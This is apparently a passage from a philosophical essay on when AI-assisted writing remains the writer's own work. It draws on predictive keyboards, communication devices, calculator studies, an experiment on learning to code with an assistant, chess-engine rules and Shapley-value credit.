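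Phone makers are trying to fit suggestions to the individual. In June 2026 Apple announced that iOS 27 would adapt writing suggestions to how a user normally talks to each contact and draft quick replies in the user's style (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27*, 2026). This could make people's messages sound less alike. It could also make the software's influence harder to notice, because people have less reason to question a sentence that sounds like them. If a phone drafts "Can't make it, sorry!" in a man's usual style before he has decided whether to go, the message sounds like him but doesn't reflect a decision he has made.

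### The argument that there is no sharp line

The relationship between the two formulas seems to support a tempting argument for treating all AI help alike:

1. When a program corrects a typo, the text is still entirely the writer's own.
2. If a text is entirely the writer's own, slightly more help from the program would not change that.
3. A series of slight increases leads from correcting a typo to writing the whole essay.
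4. So an essay that the program writes is entirely the writer's own.

Only small steps separate autocorrect from a program that helps with reasoning. A single phone keyboard already corrects, completes and predicts words. *Proofread* (2024) describes a Google feature that uses an LLM to fix all the errors in a passage with one tap, partly for people who type quickly without checking the screen. The next small step is a program that smooths a clumsy sentence, and the one after that is a program that fills a gap in the reasoning. The essay *Outsourcing thinking* also treats the steps as small, but as a reason for caution. It warns of an "exceptionally thin line" between getting help with spelling and having an LLM "essentially write for you".

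Premise 2 is mistaken, because the same reasoning also works in reverse. An essay that a program wrote on request isn't the user's own work. If slightly less help never makes a text her own, then even a text with one corrected typo isn't hers. A principle that supports opposite conclusions can't be right. Each small increase in help may reduce the writer's share without any single step being decisive, just as nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald.

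The formulas also show that when the typed letters dominate, different letters would have produced a different word, so the result depends on what the writer meant. As she types less, the result depends more on what people usually write. This change is gradual, and a single paragraph can contain both kinds of help, so we shouldn't expect a sharp line between them, though there are clear cases at both ends.

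Abdulhai and colleagues found that even a grammar edit can reverse a claim, so a tool's label is not enough to establish whether it changed only the wording or also the meaning. A writer who says "I only used it for grammar" may be describing her request accurately but be mistaken about what the edit changed.

### People who speak by selecting phrases

Some people who can't speak, because of conditions such as motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy, communicate by choosing letters, words or whole phrases that a device predicts. They may select these with their eyes, a switch or a single muscle, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did with his cheek. Such devices often allow fewer than 15 words a minute, while ordinary conversation runs at about 150, so whether someone can take part in a conversation may depend on how good the predictions are.

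Suppose a nurse asks a man whether he would like visitors, and his device offers "Yes, please", "Not today" and "Maybe later". He picks "Not today" because his last visitor exhausted him. He supplied at most 1.6 bits of information and wrote none of the words, yet the answer is completely his own. If he had slept better, he would have picked a different answer. So a person doesn't have to produce the words, or even most of the information in them, for the thought to be theirs.

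A user may select a suggestion that doesn't express what he thinks. Suppose he wants to tell his daughter that he is terrified of an operation, and the device suggests "I'm a bit worried about the operation". Spelling out his own sentence would take two minutes, so he settles for the suggestion. He knows it isn't quite what he meant, so the device hasn't changed his thought, but it has made that thought slow to express.

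If the nurse instead asks what he thinks of the hospital's new visiting rules, and he has no opinion yet, he is in much the same position as the people in the Cornell experiments. But they could type a sentence of their own in a few seconds. Rejecting all three suggestions takes him far more time and effort, so it matters more that the suggestions express different views.

People catch wrong predictions when the device makes them easy to notice. *Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards* (2024) studied blind people who typed on a phone that read their words aloud. With word prediction, they corrected more errors (7.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent without it) and left fewer uncorrected (2.4 percent, compared with 3.2 percent). The study's explanation is that they heard a wrong word as soon as it entered the text and didn't want it to change their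 message. But they were typing set phrases, so they always knew which words were right.

We should normally presume that a disabled person's selections are their own, since wrongly denying it would take away their voice. But the presumption can fail, as it did with facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand or arm while the person typed. Many families believed they were hearing from a silent relative for the first time. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures and asked the person to type what they had seen. The answers named the picture the helper had seen. Many helpers had believed they were contributing nothing.

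A similar check would work for a predictive device. Someone could ask the user about something that only the user has seen and that the program can't guess from earlier conversations. If the user rejects the likely suggestions and gives the right answer, he is the one speaking.

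## Calculators and handing over a defined step

People who compare an LLM to a calculator, unlike those who compare it to a keyboard, admit that the machine does some of the work. They argue that the user can hand that part over and still have done the thinking. Druckenmiller made this comparison in 2026, but it was popular within two months of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing", as Romero (2023) reported. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students in Tokyo that it was "sort of like a calculator for words", according to The Japan Times (2023). He repeated the comparison a year later, in Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024).

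Altman has since become more careful. In an August 2025 interview (The Singju Post, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*), the interviewer raised the defence that people got calculators and moved on to harder maths. "It's different," Altman replied. He said that some people clearly use ChatGPT to avoid thinking, while others use it to think more than they ever have. If so, the comparison holds for only some users, and its defenders need to explain which ones.

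### Three stages of a task

*The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) divides work with a tool into three stages. The user provides an input, such as numbers or a question. The tool transforms it, and the user then interprets and checks the output. A calculator takes over only the middle stage, but an LLM can take over all three.

Their example is a group of friends splitting a bill. A calculator can add and divide, but it can't determine which numbers to add or why to divide. Suppose four friends owe £104, including £24 for wine that one of them didn't drink. They decide that all four should share the food and only three should share the wine. The calculator gives 80 ÷ 4 = 20 and 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so the drinkers owe £28 each and the fourth friend owes £20. They can check that these amounts add up to £104. If they had typed 104 ÷ 4, the calculator would have correctly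 given 26, but the fourth friend would have overpaid by £6.

One of them could instead photograph the receipt and ask an LLM what everyone owes. The LLM might read the prices, assume an equal split, do the division and write a message to the group asking for £26 each. It would then have settled what was fair as well as doing the arithmetic.

Writing an essay can involve the same three stages. When a student writes about whether 16-year-olds should vote, her input is the position she takes and the evidence she thinks relevant. The transformation is turning these into an argument. At the output stage, she checks whether the evidence is true and the conclusion follows. An LLM can suggest the position, write the argument and add a paragraph answering objections, so that the essay looks as if somebody has already checked it.

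Voinea and colleagues describe two ways a teacher could set such an essay. In the first, the teacher says nothing about LLMs and rewards structure and fluency, so a lightly edited LLM essay can score well. In the second, students may use an LLM only to explore ideas. They keep a log explaining why they chose their angle and how the LLM influenced the choice, write the key sections themselves, check at least one claim or source, and discuss the essay after handing it in.

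The three-stage model leaves out one difference between the essay and the bill. The bill has only one right answer once the friends have chosen their numbers and operations, but the student could still write many different essays after choosing a side and gathering her evidence. She might argue that 16-year-olds pay tax, or that people who vote young keep voting, and each argument would commit her to different claims. An LLM that did only the middle stage would still choose the argument for her.

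So a calculator is harmless because its user's choices determine the answer, and not merely because it does the middle stage. The friends' reasons controlled the answer even though none of them did the division. If they had thought differently about the wine, they would have pressed different keys and got a different result.

Voinea and colleagues say that students learn only if they keep some agency and responsibility "at one or more stages". This condition is easy to meet, since anyone who types a question into an LLM has provided an input, including the neighbour who asked for five arguments to keep the library open.

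### Completeness, scope and the cost of checking

Voinea and colleagues name three differences between the tools, and only some of them bear on whose thinking it is.

One difference is that an LLM's answer looks complete. A calculator shows a bare number that somebody still has to interpret, while an LLM produces polished prose that makes it tempting to stop there. This contrast holds for most essays, but not for every task. For a child with a page of sums for homework, the number on the display is the finished answer. Users can also resist the temptation to stop, and designers can reduce it. Voinea and colleagues themselves suggest a study mode that gives hints or partial solutions. Users are more likely to hand over too much when an answer looks complete, but that doesn't show that any particular user has.

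The second difference is scope. A calculator can't decide which sum to do, whereas an LLM can do the whole job. Here too, a person may use only part of what the tool can do. Scope matters most to an outsider, who learns much more about what the person did from "I used a calculator" than from "I used an LLM".

The third difference is the effort of checking the result. A calculator gives the right result if its inputs are right, but an LLM can give a false answer even to a well-written request. Voinea and colleagues attribute this to generation being probabilistic rather than deterministic. Whether a user can trust a tool depends on how often it is wrong and how easily the user can find out, rather than on whether its output is random. A program that gave the same wrong date for a battle every time would be no easier to trust.

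In *LLMs are not calculators* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Jackson notes that for many problems, finding an answer is far harder than checking one. His example is finding values that make a logical formula true. The formula "P and (not-P or Q)", for instance, is true only when P and Q are both true. With two variables there are only four combinations to try, but with 30 there are over a billion. Yet anyone can check a proposed answer by putting the values into the formula.

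Checking would be easy if every request to an LLM were like this, but Jackson argues that it often isn't. Many users don't bother to check, especially near a deadline, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out. Students in his software class insisted that the framework he had assigned lacked certain features, although a quick search of the public documentation would have found them. A reader can check every sentence in an LLM's list of the causes of inflation and still not learn that it omitted the most important one.

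Of the three differences, this one is the most relevant to ownership. If the friends doubt the £28 figure, they can work it out by hand and see whether it follows from what they decided. The student can't do the same with her essay, because nothing she decided implies that it should be about tax.

### An LLM that does one checkable step

An LLM can work like a calculator when the user hands over a single, well-defined step. Suppose a historian asks one to put her 60 sources in alphabetical order. She chose the order, there is only one right result, and she can check it by counting the entries and reading down the list. No one would say the LLM had done any of her work as a historian. If she asks it to summarise each source in a sentence, however, she is handing over judgements about what matters.

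But a calculator can't go beyond the step it is given, while an LLM may be limited only by the wording of the request. The grammar edit that reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars is one example. Jackson saw a larger one in an assignment for which he recommended a tool that let students control exactly what the LLM worked on. He warned them against more automated tools such as Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, but almost 80 percent seem to have used them anyway. Cursor altered the underlying framework to suit the assignment, which broke it, and the students apparently didn't notice. So the historian should also check that the LLM hasn't "corrected" any of her titles.

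Software that solves algebra step by step has the opposite problem, because it stays within its task but seems to do too much of it. Suppose a shopkeeper has two suppliers. One charges £3 a box and gives her the first four free, and the other charges £2 a box plus £5 for delivery. To find how many boxes would cost the same from both, she writes 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The software expands this to 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, rearranges it and gives x = 17. She can check that 17 boxes cost £39 from either supplier.

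Voinea and colleagues count symbolic algebra among the things calculators do, which is surely right for the shopkeeper. She turned her problem into an equation and will use the answer to choose a supplier. But they also say that a calculator's user must select the operations, and here the software selected them when it expanded the brackets and subtracted 2x. A pupil who uses the software for the homework problem "Solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5" has handed over everything the exercise was meant to teach. The textbook supplied the equation, and the pupil has nothing to interpret at the end.

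The same software, given the same equation, is therefore just a calculator for one of them and a substitute for thinking for the other. Even a pocket calculator does all the work for a seven-year-old learning 7 × 8. What counts as the middle stage depends on where the task begins and ends.

### What calculators did to pupils' arithmetic

When calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, some teachers feared that children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead", a 1975 phrase that Voinea and colleagues quote. Researchers then ran enough studies for others to combine in meta-analyses, which convert each result into an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

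Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984) combined 529 effects from 79 reports, and Hembree and Donald Dessart published the results as an article in 1986. When pupils used calculators alongside traditional teaching, the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills.

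*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 307 effects from 53 later studies, and an article followed in 2003. In both analyses, the results depended partly on whether pupils who had learned with calculators could also use them in the test.

| Calculators in the test | Hembree | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Pupils of low and average ability improved in computation and problem solving, and those of high ability in problem solving only | Pupils of all grades and abilities improved in basic operations and problem solving |
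| Not allowed | Pupils of average ability improved in both, except in fourth grade, and the rest did not benefit | Problem solving improved. Basic operations improved for low-ability pupils and average high-school pupils, with no change for the rest |

Voinea and colleagues, who reviewed these and two other meta-analyses, describe the average effects as small to moderate and mostly positive.

The first row partly measures the calculator, because a pupil who may use one in the test will make fewer arithmetic mistakes whether or not she has learned anything. The second row is better evidence about the pupil, and it gives little support to the fear about dead batteries. But these pupils were also learning arithmetic by hand, so the studies don't show what would happen if calculators replaced that teaching. Ellington also found too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills over time.

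Later advice to schools reflects both the benefits and the exception. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that teachers show them how to estimate answers first. Estimating lets a pupil check the calculator's output. If she knows that 347 × 29 must be a little under 350 × 30, or 10,500, she will notice her typing mistake when the display shows 100,630.

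### Learning to code with an LLM

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test of LLMs. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

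The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17 percent), or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

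| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
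| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The three-stage model fits this table well. The top group handed over the transformation but took back the output by making sure they understood it. The bottom group often wrote code themselves but handed over the checking, and scored even lower than people who handed over the writing. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the two people in the top group may have been unusually curious programmers who would have done well anyway. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish that these habits caused the scores.

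The gap between the AI group and the other group is stronger evidence, because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to them at random. The quiz is also close to the understanding test, since people had to explain code and find errors in it. On average, people who had the assistant understood less of what they had just produced.

Most of the pupils with calculators also practised by hand, while the programmers were new to Trio and had an assistant that could do everything the quiz would test. Because of this difference, the results don't show that calculators are safe for learners and LLMs are not. The closest parallel in the calculator studies is the fourth grade, where Hembree also found harm.

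Other experiments with LLMs disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains without it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, found that AI help improved performance at the time but harmed it afterwards, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between kinds of user have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, but they point in the same direction.

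### What exam rules show

For decades, examiners have had to decide when a calculator keeps a test from measuring what it is meant to measure. Ellington reports that by 1978 some teachers were designing tests in which a calculator would neither help nor hinder, and that a 1993 review described testing boards doing much the same because calculators could answer purely computational questions.

The principle is that candidates may use a calculator when the test isn't meant to measure arithmetic. Suppose a candidate in a physics exam has to work out how far a car travels while braking to a stop from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared. She needs to know that the distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 900 ÷ 12, or 75 metres. She can do the division on a calculator and still show that she understands the physics. But if 900 ÷ 12 is a question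 in an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds, a child who uses a calculator shows only that he can operate it.

The calculator did the same division for the physics student and the child, but we would call only the physics student's answer her own work, because the two tests measure different abilities. Even the same pupils can need different rules for different lessons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, a teacher gave her fourth-graders an exercise based on a menu, and thought that without calculators they would have got "hopelessly bogged down" in adding up the prices and missed its point. In a lesson on addition, they would have needed to add the prices themselves. Chess players may not use engines in competition for the same reason, since the game tests how well they choose moves.

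This principle allows some uses of an LLM that a blanket ban would forbid. A chemistry student with weak English could have an LLM correct the grammar in her lab report, provided the chemistry stays the same, because nobody is marking her English. The same correction would be cheating in a language exam.

A rule can't change who did the thinking, and this limits what the argument from exams can prove. If the exam board banned calculators tomorrow, the physics candidate would still have reasoned about the car in the same way. The purpose of a test determines which part of the thinking the examiner is asking about, but whether the candidate did that part depends on what happened while she worked. Whether work is "one's own" therefore depends partly on what the work is meant to show, though someone who borrows an argument can't make it their own by declaring that arguments don't matter.

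Romero quotes Altman's original defence that schools "adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". They could do so because they could still test whether a pupil with a calculator knew how to set up a problem and make sense of the answer. An LLM can do both in a take-home essay. Schools can still test whether students can reason, but they may have to question them about their essays or have them write where no LLM is available.

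Outside schools, people rarely state what a piece of writing is meant to show. If readers of Druckenmiller's article wanted only his judgement of the Treasury's policy, then he could hand the wording to an AI, just as a student could hand the division in the physics question to a calculator. This holds only if he had already reached the judgement himself, or if the AI proposed it and he tested it against what he knows about bonds.

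## Chess engines and choosing among suggested moves

A calculator carries out a step its user has already chosen, while a chess engine suggests the next move, which is what a player has to decide. The engine is therefore the closest of the three analogies to a program that supplies content. Anyone who compares an LLM to a chess engine has to argue that people can do their own thinking by choosing among suggestions.

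Suppose White is about to make the third move in a common opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6). An engine might display this, though the scores here are invented:

| Rank | Move | Score | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop to b5 | +0.3 | a6, Ba4, Nf6 |
| 2 | Bishop to c4 | +0.2 | Nf6, d3, Bc5 |
| 3 | Pawn to d4 | +0.1 | exd4, Nxd4, Nf6 |

The score estimates White's advantage, traditionally measured in pawns, so +0.3 is a slight edge for White. The continuation is the line of play if both sides choose the moves the engine rates best. The engine produces both by looking many moves ahead, evaluating the positions it reaches and working backwards. A move that wins a pawn for White gets a very low score if Black's best reply wins White's queen.

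The display contains no reasons. A player who wants to know why the bishop belongs on b5 has to play through the continuation, try the alternatives and see what goes wrong with them. She can instead defer to the engine and play its first choice because the engine ranks it highest. She makes the same move either way, so a reader can't tell from the record of the game which she did.

### Four practices and their rules

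An argument from analogy needs a familiar case that people agree on, but views on engine use differ between kinds of chess.

In over-the-board chess, which is played in person, Article 11 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) laws forbids players to use notes, advice or any other source of information, or to analyse on a second board, during play. A player carrying a phone normally loses the game.

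Correspondence players usually have 50 days for every ten moves. The current rulebook of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2026), lets them consult engines, books and databases, so a player may copy a move from an engine that would beat the world champion. Every rated event must allow computers. The rulebook also says that players "must decide their own moves", and it bans advice from other people, except among teammates in a team event.

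A rule like that can't be meant to ensure that the player did the thinking. Fairness explains it better, since the rulebook treats engines as "publicly available" sources and not everyone has a grandmaster to ask. But access to computing power is unequal. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, says in American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that sanctions kept Russian players from high-performance computers. He thinks this was the main reason they finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad.

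Some organisers offer games both with and without engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America allows engines in "Advanced" games, while players in "Traditional" games may use books and databases but no engine, according to CCLA's *Rules of Play*. The rules committee of the world federation, ICCF, discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

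The other two practices are freestyle tournaments, in which people and engines play as a team, and preparation at home with an engine before an over-the-board game.

| Practice | Engine during the game | Advice from people during the game | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-board chess | No | No | The player |
| Correspondence chess | Yes | Only from teammates in team events | The player |
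| Freestyle chess | Yes | Yes | The team |
| Opening prepared at home | No, but freely beforehand | No, but freely beforehand | The player |

### Moves prepared at home

Suppose an engine finds a surprising sacrifice on move 16 of a well-known opening. A grandmaster memorises it along with the best answers to a dozen replies, plays it the next day and wins. She has broken no rule. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating with devices or advice as happening "during a game", and describe the forbidden information as coming from sources other than the player, such as books, notes or coaches. Once she has memorised the sacrifice, it counts under the rules as coming from her.

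The four tests of ownership don't explain this verdict. The sacrifice fails the origin test, because the engine found it. It passes the control test if she rejected two other ideas and picked this one because her opponent dislikes defending, but not if she memorised whatever her coach sent her.

Understanding comes closer to being necessary for winning, because most opponents sooner or later play something she hasn't prepared for, and then she has to find good moves herself. If she learned her moves as the student learned his proof, without seeing why they work, she is likely to go wrong at that point. But if her opponent blunders on move 17, she may never have to find moves on her own, and she still gets the full point.

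She also passes the answerability test, since she made the moves and would have taken the loss if they had failed. But a player who received forbidden help during the game would pass it too, and the chess world treats the two players very differently.

The difference is when the player gets help. Over-the-board chess, like an exam without calculators, tests what people can do with what is already in their heads. Inga, who remembers the museum's address, could play an opening she had memorised, but Otto would not be allowed to use his notebook. The grandmaster deserves credit for preparing, for remembering and for whatever she works out after her preparation ends, but not for discovering the sacrifice.

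Someone who rehearses with an LLM before a live debate is in a similar position, because the other side will ask questions that she didn't rehearse. But a columnist who publishes what the LLM wrote doesn't have to continue without help, because his readers see only what he prepared.

### Teams of people and engines

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov (2010) describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players used chess software. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov attributes the draw to losing his advantage in calculation, since neither player had to worry about tactical blunders. The ten games in these two matches are too few to measure the effect, but they suggest that an engine can make two players' results more equal without making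 their abilities more equal.

Kasparov had hoped that engines would free players to be more creative. In a talk reported in ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, he discussed a pawn advance from a game he had played the previous day against Viswanathan Anand. He said that with a computer he would have entered the move and checked all the lines, perhaps in less than five minutes. "I know where to go," he added. Here the player has the idea and uses the engine to check it for flaws, so the move can easily pass both the origin test and the control test.

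In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a freestyle chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the chess supercomputer Hydra did not reach the last eight. Several strong grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives Cramton's rating as 1685 and Stephen's as just under 1400, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500.

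Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one, even when both had engines. The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. The partners then analysed different lines. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had also learned which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge.

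Their win against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final shows that a good game can draw on several sources. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games between engines. On move 7 the team chose a slightly less convenient move because it was the usual one, and they thought Dobrov would answer it without thinking. The attacking idea on move 16 came from a correspondence game that Stephen had found months earlier. On move 18 they dropped the queen move he had prepared, because they looked again and saw that a different one kept Black's rook from joining the defence.

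On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move. The team moved the queen instead, because this would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. He moved his queen, and the team played the engines' pawn move on the next turn and went on to win.

The two men chose the queen move for a reason that didn't come from the engines' ranking, though their win doesn't prove the move was better. Druckenmiller's statement that he rejected many of the AI's suggestions would be better evidence of control if he had described even one rejection in this much detail.

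This tournament is too little evidence for a general theory of teamwork. It was a single event, and the winners exploited a weakness of the engines of the time, which often missed dangers just beyond the point where they stopped calculating. Engines have become much stronger since then.

### What a person adds now

Before strong engines, correspondence championships had clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses and finished three points ahead of the field, as Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The standings of the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* show that its winner had three wins and 13 draws. By then, 80 to 90 percent of games between leading players were ending in draws, according to ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015).

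In the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final, which Edwards won, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of that player's losses through an engine and found that the positions were even when the games ended. The contributor guessed that the player had special circumstances. Edwards says he got very lucky in the final. During the next final, a contributor to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said he wouldn't be surprised if there were just one win, because somebody had miscopied the engine's move.

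The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026 the players had finished 54 percent of the games, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

The results suggest that human judgement no longer makes a large difference at this level, since otherwise we would expect the better judges to win sometimes. They don't show that people add nothing, as one reader concluded in the comments on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, complaining that computers play each other in these games instead of humans. A person might improve on the engine's choices and still draw because the opponent's engine defends so well. The games also don't compare a person using an engine with an engine alone, since every player uses one.

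The federation has looked for other ways to separate its players. Organisers of some events may break ties by counting how often each player predicted the opponent's next move. This rewards a real skill, but when everyone has a similar engine, much of that skill may be knowing what the engine will recommend.

The federation also continues to award titles to people. *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner* (Frerichs, 2026) lists 841 titles granted between April 2025 and May 2026, including 27 grandmaster titles. Eight of the 841 were for arbiters and the rest were for players. A title certifies that someone achieved the required results under the federation's rules, which a player can do even if the engine found most of the moves.

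Experiments that predate today's LLMs show a similar pattern outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to lose on tasks that involved making decisions and to gain on tasks that involved creating something.

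Correspondence chess since then is an extreme example of a person working with a much stronger machine. In many of those experiments, the person made the team worse. The correspondence results don't show this, perhaps because a player has weeks to check whether overruling the engine would be a mistake.

This doesn't mean that people will soon have nothing to add to an LLM's essays. In chess, both players want to win, and the result shows whose judgement was better. When a columnist rejects an LLM's argument against the Treasury because he cares more about pensioners than bondholders, no such result can prove him wrong. An engine's user has good reason to defer to it because it is usually right about which moves win, but LLMs have no comparable record of choosing well among defensible opinions.

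### Three moves out of forty

Counting moves can make a game seem more the player's own than it was. If an engine chose three of her forty moves, she still chose 92.5 percent of them herself.

Suppose that 37 of a player's 40 moves are routine and three are critical. In each critical position only one move avoids defeat, and she has an even chance of finding it. Without help, she has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting through all three. With an engine's help on just those moves, 7.5 percent of the total, she gets through every time, which makes her eight times as likely to survive.

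Counting moves can also overstate the engine's help. Suppose she consults the engine on 30 of her 40 moves in another game, and each time it recommends the move she was about to play. She would have played the same moves without it.

FIDE's statistics on suspected cheating measure how often a player's moves match the engine's and how far her moves fall short of the engine's on average, and they compare her performance with what her rating predicts. In over-the-board games, FIDE presumes cheating without other evidence only if her result is at least five standard deviations above that prediction, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million cases. The calculation estimates how unlikely a player with her rating would be to play so well, but it can't identify which of the ideas were hers.

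Useful help can also be very brief. Naming one of 30 legal moves takes log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. If a player is already hesitating between two moves, one bit is enough to tell her which to play. One bit is also enough to tell her that the position contains something special, though not what it is. That can help a strong player a great deal, because she will often solve a position in a puzzle book but miss the same idea in a game, where she doesn't know there is something to find.

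If she finds the winning move after a hint like that, she has worked it out herself. She can explain why it wins and why the alternatives don't, and she would have rejected it if her analysis had shown a flaw, so the move passes the understanding and control tests. But she might never have looked for it without the hint, so she deserves much less credit for the win than for the analysis. Similarly, an editor who writes "Are you sure?" beside a paragraph can prompt a columnist to find a mistake and correct it on his own.

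### Dividing the credit

How much each partner changes the expected result is a better measure than the number of moves each contributes. Suppose a player would average 0.4 points per game against a certain opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. An engine would average 0.9 against the same opponent, and so would the player and engine together. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match what correspondence chess suggests.

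The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result like this one. Partners join one at a time, and each partner's share is the average of what that partner adds on joining, taken over every possible order. The score is 0 if nobody plays.

| Order of joining | Human adds | Engine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, then engine | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Engine first, then human | 0 | 0.9 |
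| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The shares add up to 0.9, so the method gives out all of the credit and no more. It also treats the partners alike, since neither benefits from being listed first. Both properties are attractive to anyone who has to split prize money.

The human gets 0.2 even though the engine would have done just as well without him, because the method also counts what he could have achieved on his own. It can even give positive credit to someone who lowers the team's score. If he overrules the engine so often that the team scores only 0.8, he adds −0.1 when he joins second, but his average is still (0.4 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.15. Only the second row of the table shows whether he helped the engine. His contribution there is 0, or −0.1 if he overrules the engine this often.

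A more basic objection is that a share in causing a result isn't a share in authorship. The engine and its electricity together score 0.9, but either alone would score 0. The Shapley value therefore gives the power supply half the credit, 0.45, even though the electricity company didn't think of any of the moves.

A defender could reply that only partners who make choices should be included. That excludes the electricity company, but it doesn't distinguish between two players who both score 0.4 alone and 0.9 with the engine. One copies the top move every time while watching television. The other spends an hour on each position, works out why the second and third moves are worse, and would overrule the engine if she found a mistake. She never finds one, so she plays the same moves as the first player and gets the same results. Both receive 0.2, although only she can claim to have thought the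 games through.

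## Suggested reasoning steps and who makes the judgement

The two chess players who made identical moves, one by copying the engine and the other by checking it, would play differently if somebody tampered with the engine so that its first choice lost a rook. The copier would play that move, while the checker would spot the problem and play something else. But if the tampering only swapped two equally good moves, the checker would find nothing wrong with the new first choice and might well play it too. Checking protects her from bad moves, but it doesn't mean she is choosing between the good ones.

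Many of the reasoning steps an LLM suggests are like those two moves. An analyst can often measure the same thing in two sensible ways, and a columnist can lead with any of several sound arguments. People who accept such suggestions usually say they still make the final decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the same assumption about experts who use an AI agent, an LLM that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The agent does the work and offers advice, and the expert supposedly still makes the decisions that matter. Whether that is true depends on what the expert would have decided if the agent had given different advice.

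### Changing what the helper knows

Researchers can find out who is deciding by changing only what the helper knows or favours and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the helper was determining at least part of it. The change has to be independent of the user's knowledge and opinions, because a helper and a user who already agree will produce the same output whoever is in control.

Tests of facilitated communication worked this way. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a test of 12 people with autism and nine helpers at a centre in New York State. Each person looked at a picture of a familiar object and typed its name with a helper's support. Sometimes the helper saw the same picture, sometimes a different one and sometimes none. When the helper hadn't seen the person's picture,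 none of the 12 typed its name correctly. When the two pictures differed, some of the typed answers named the object in the helper's picture.

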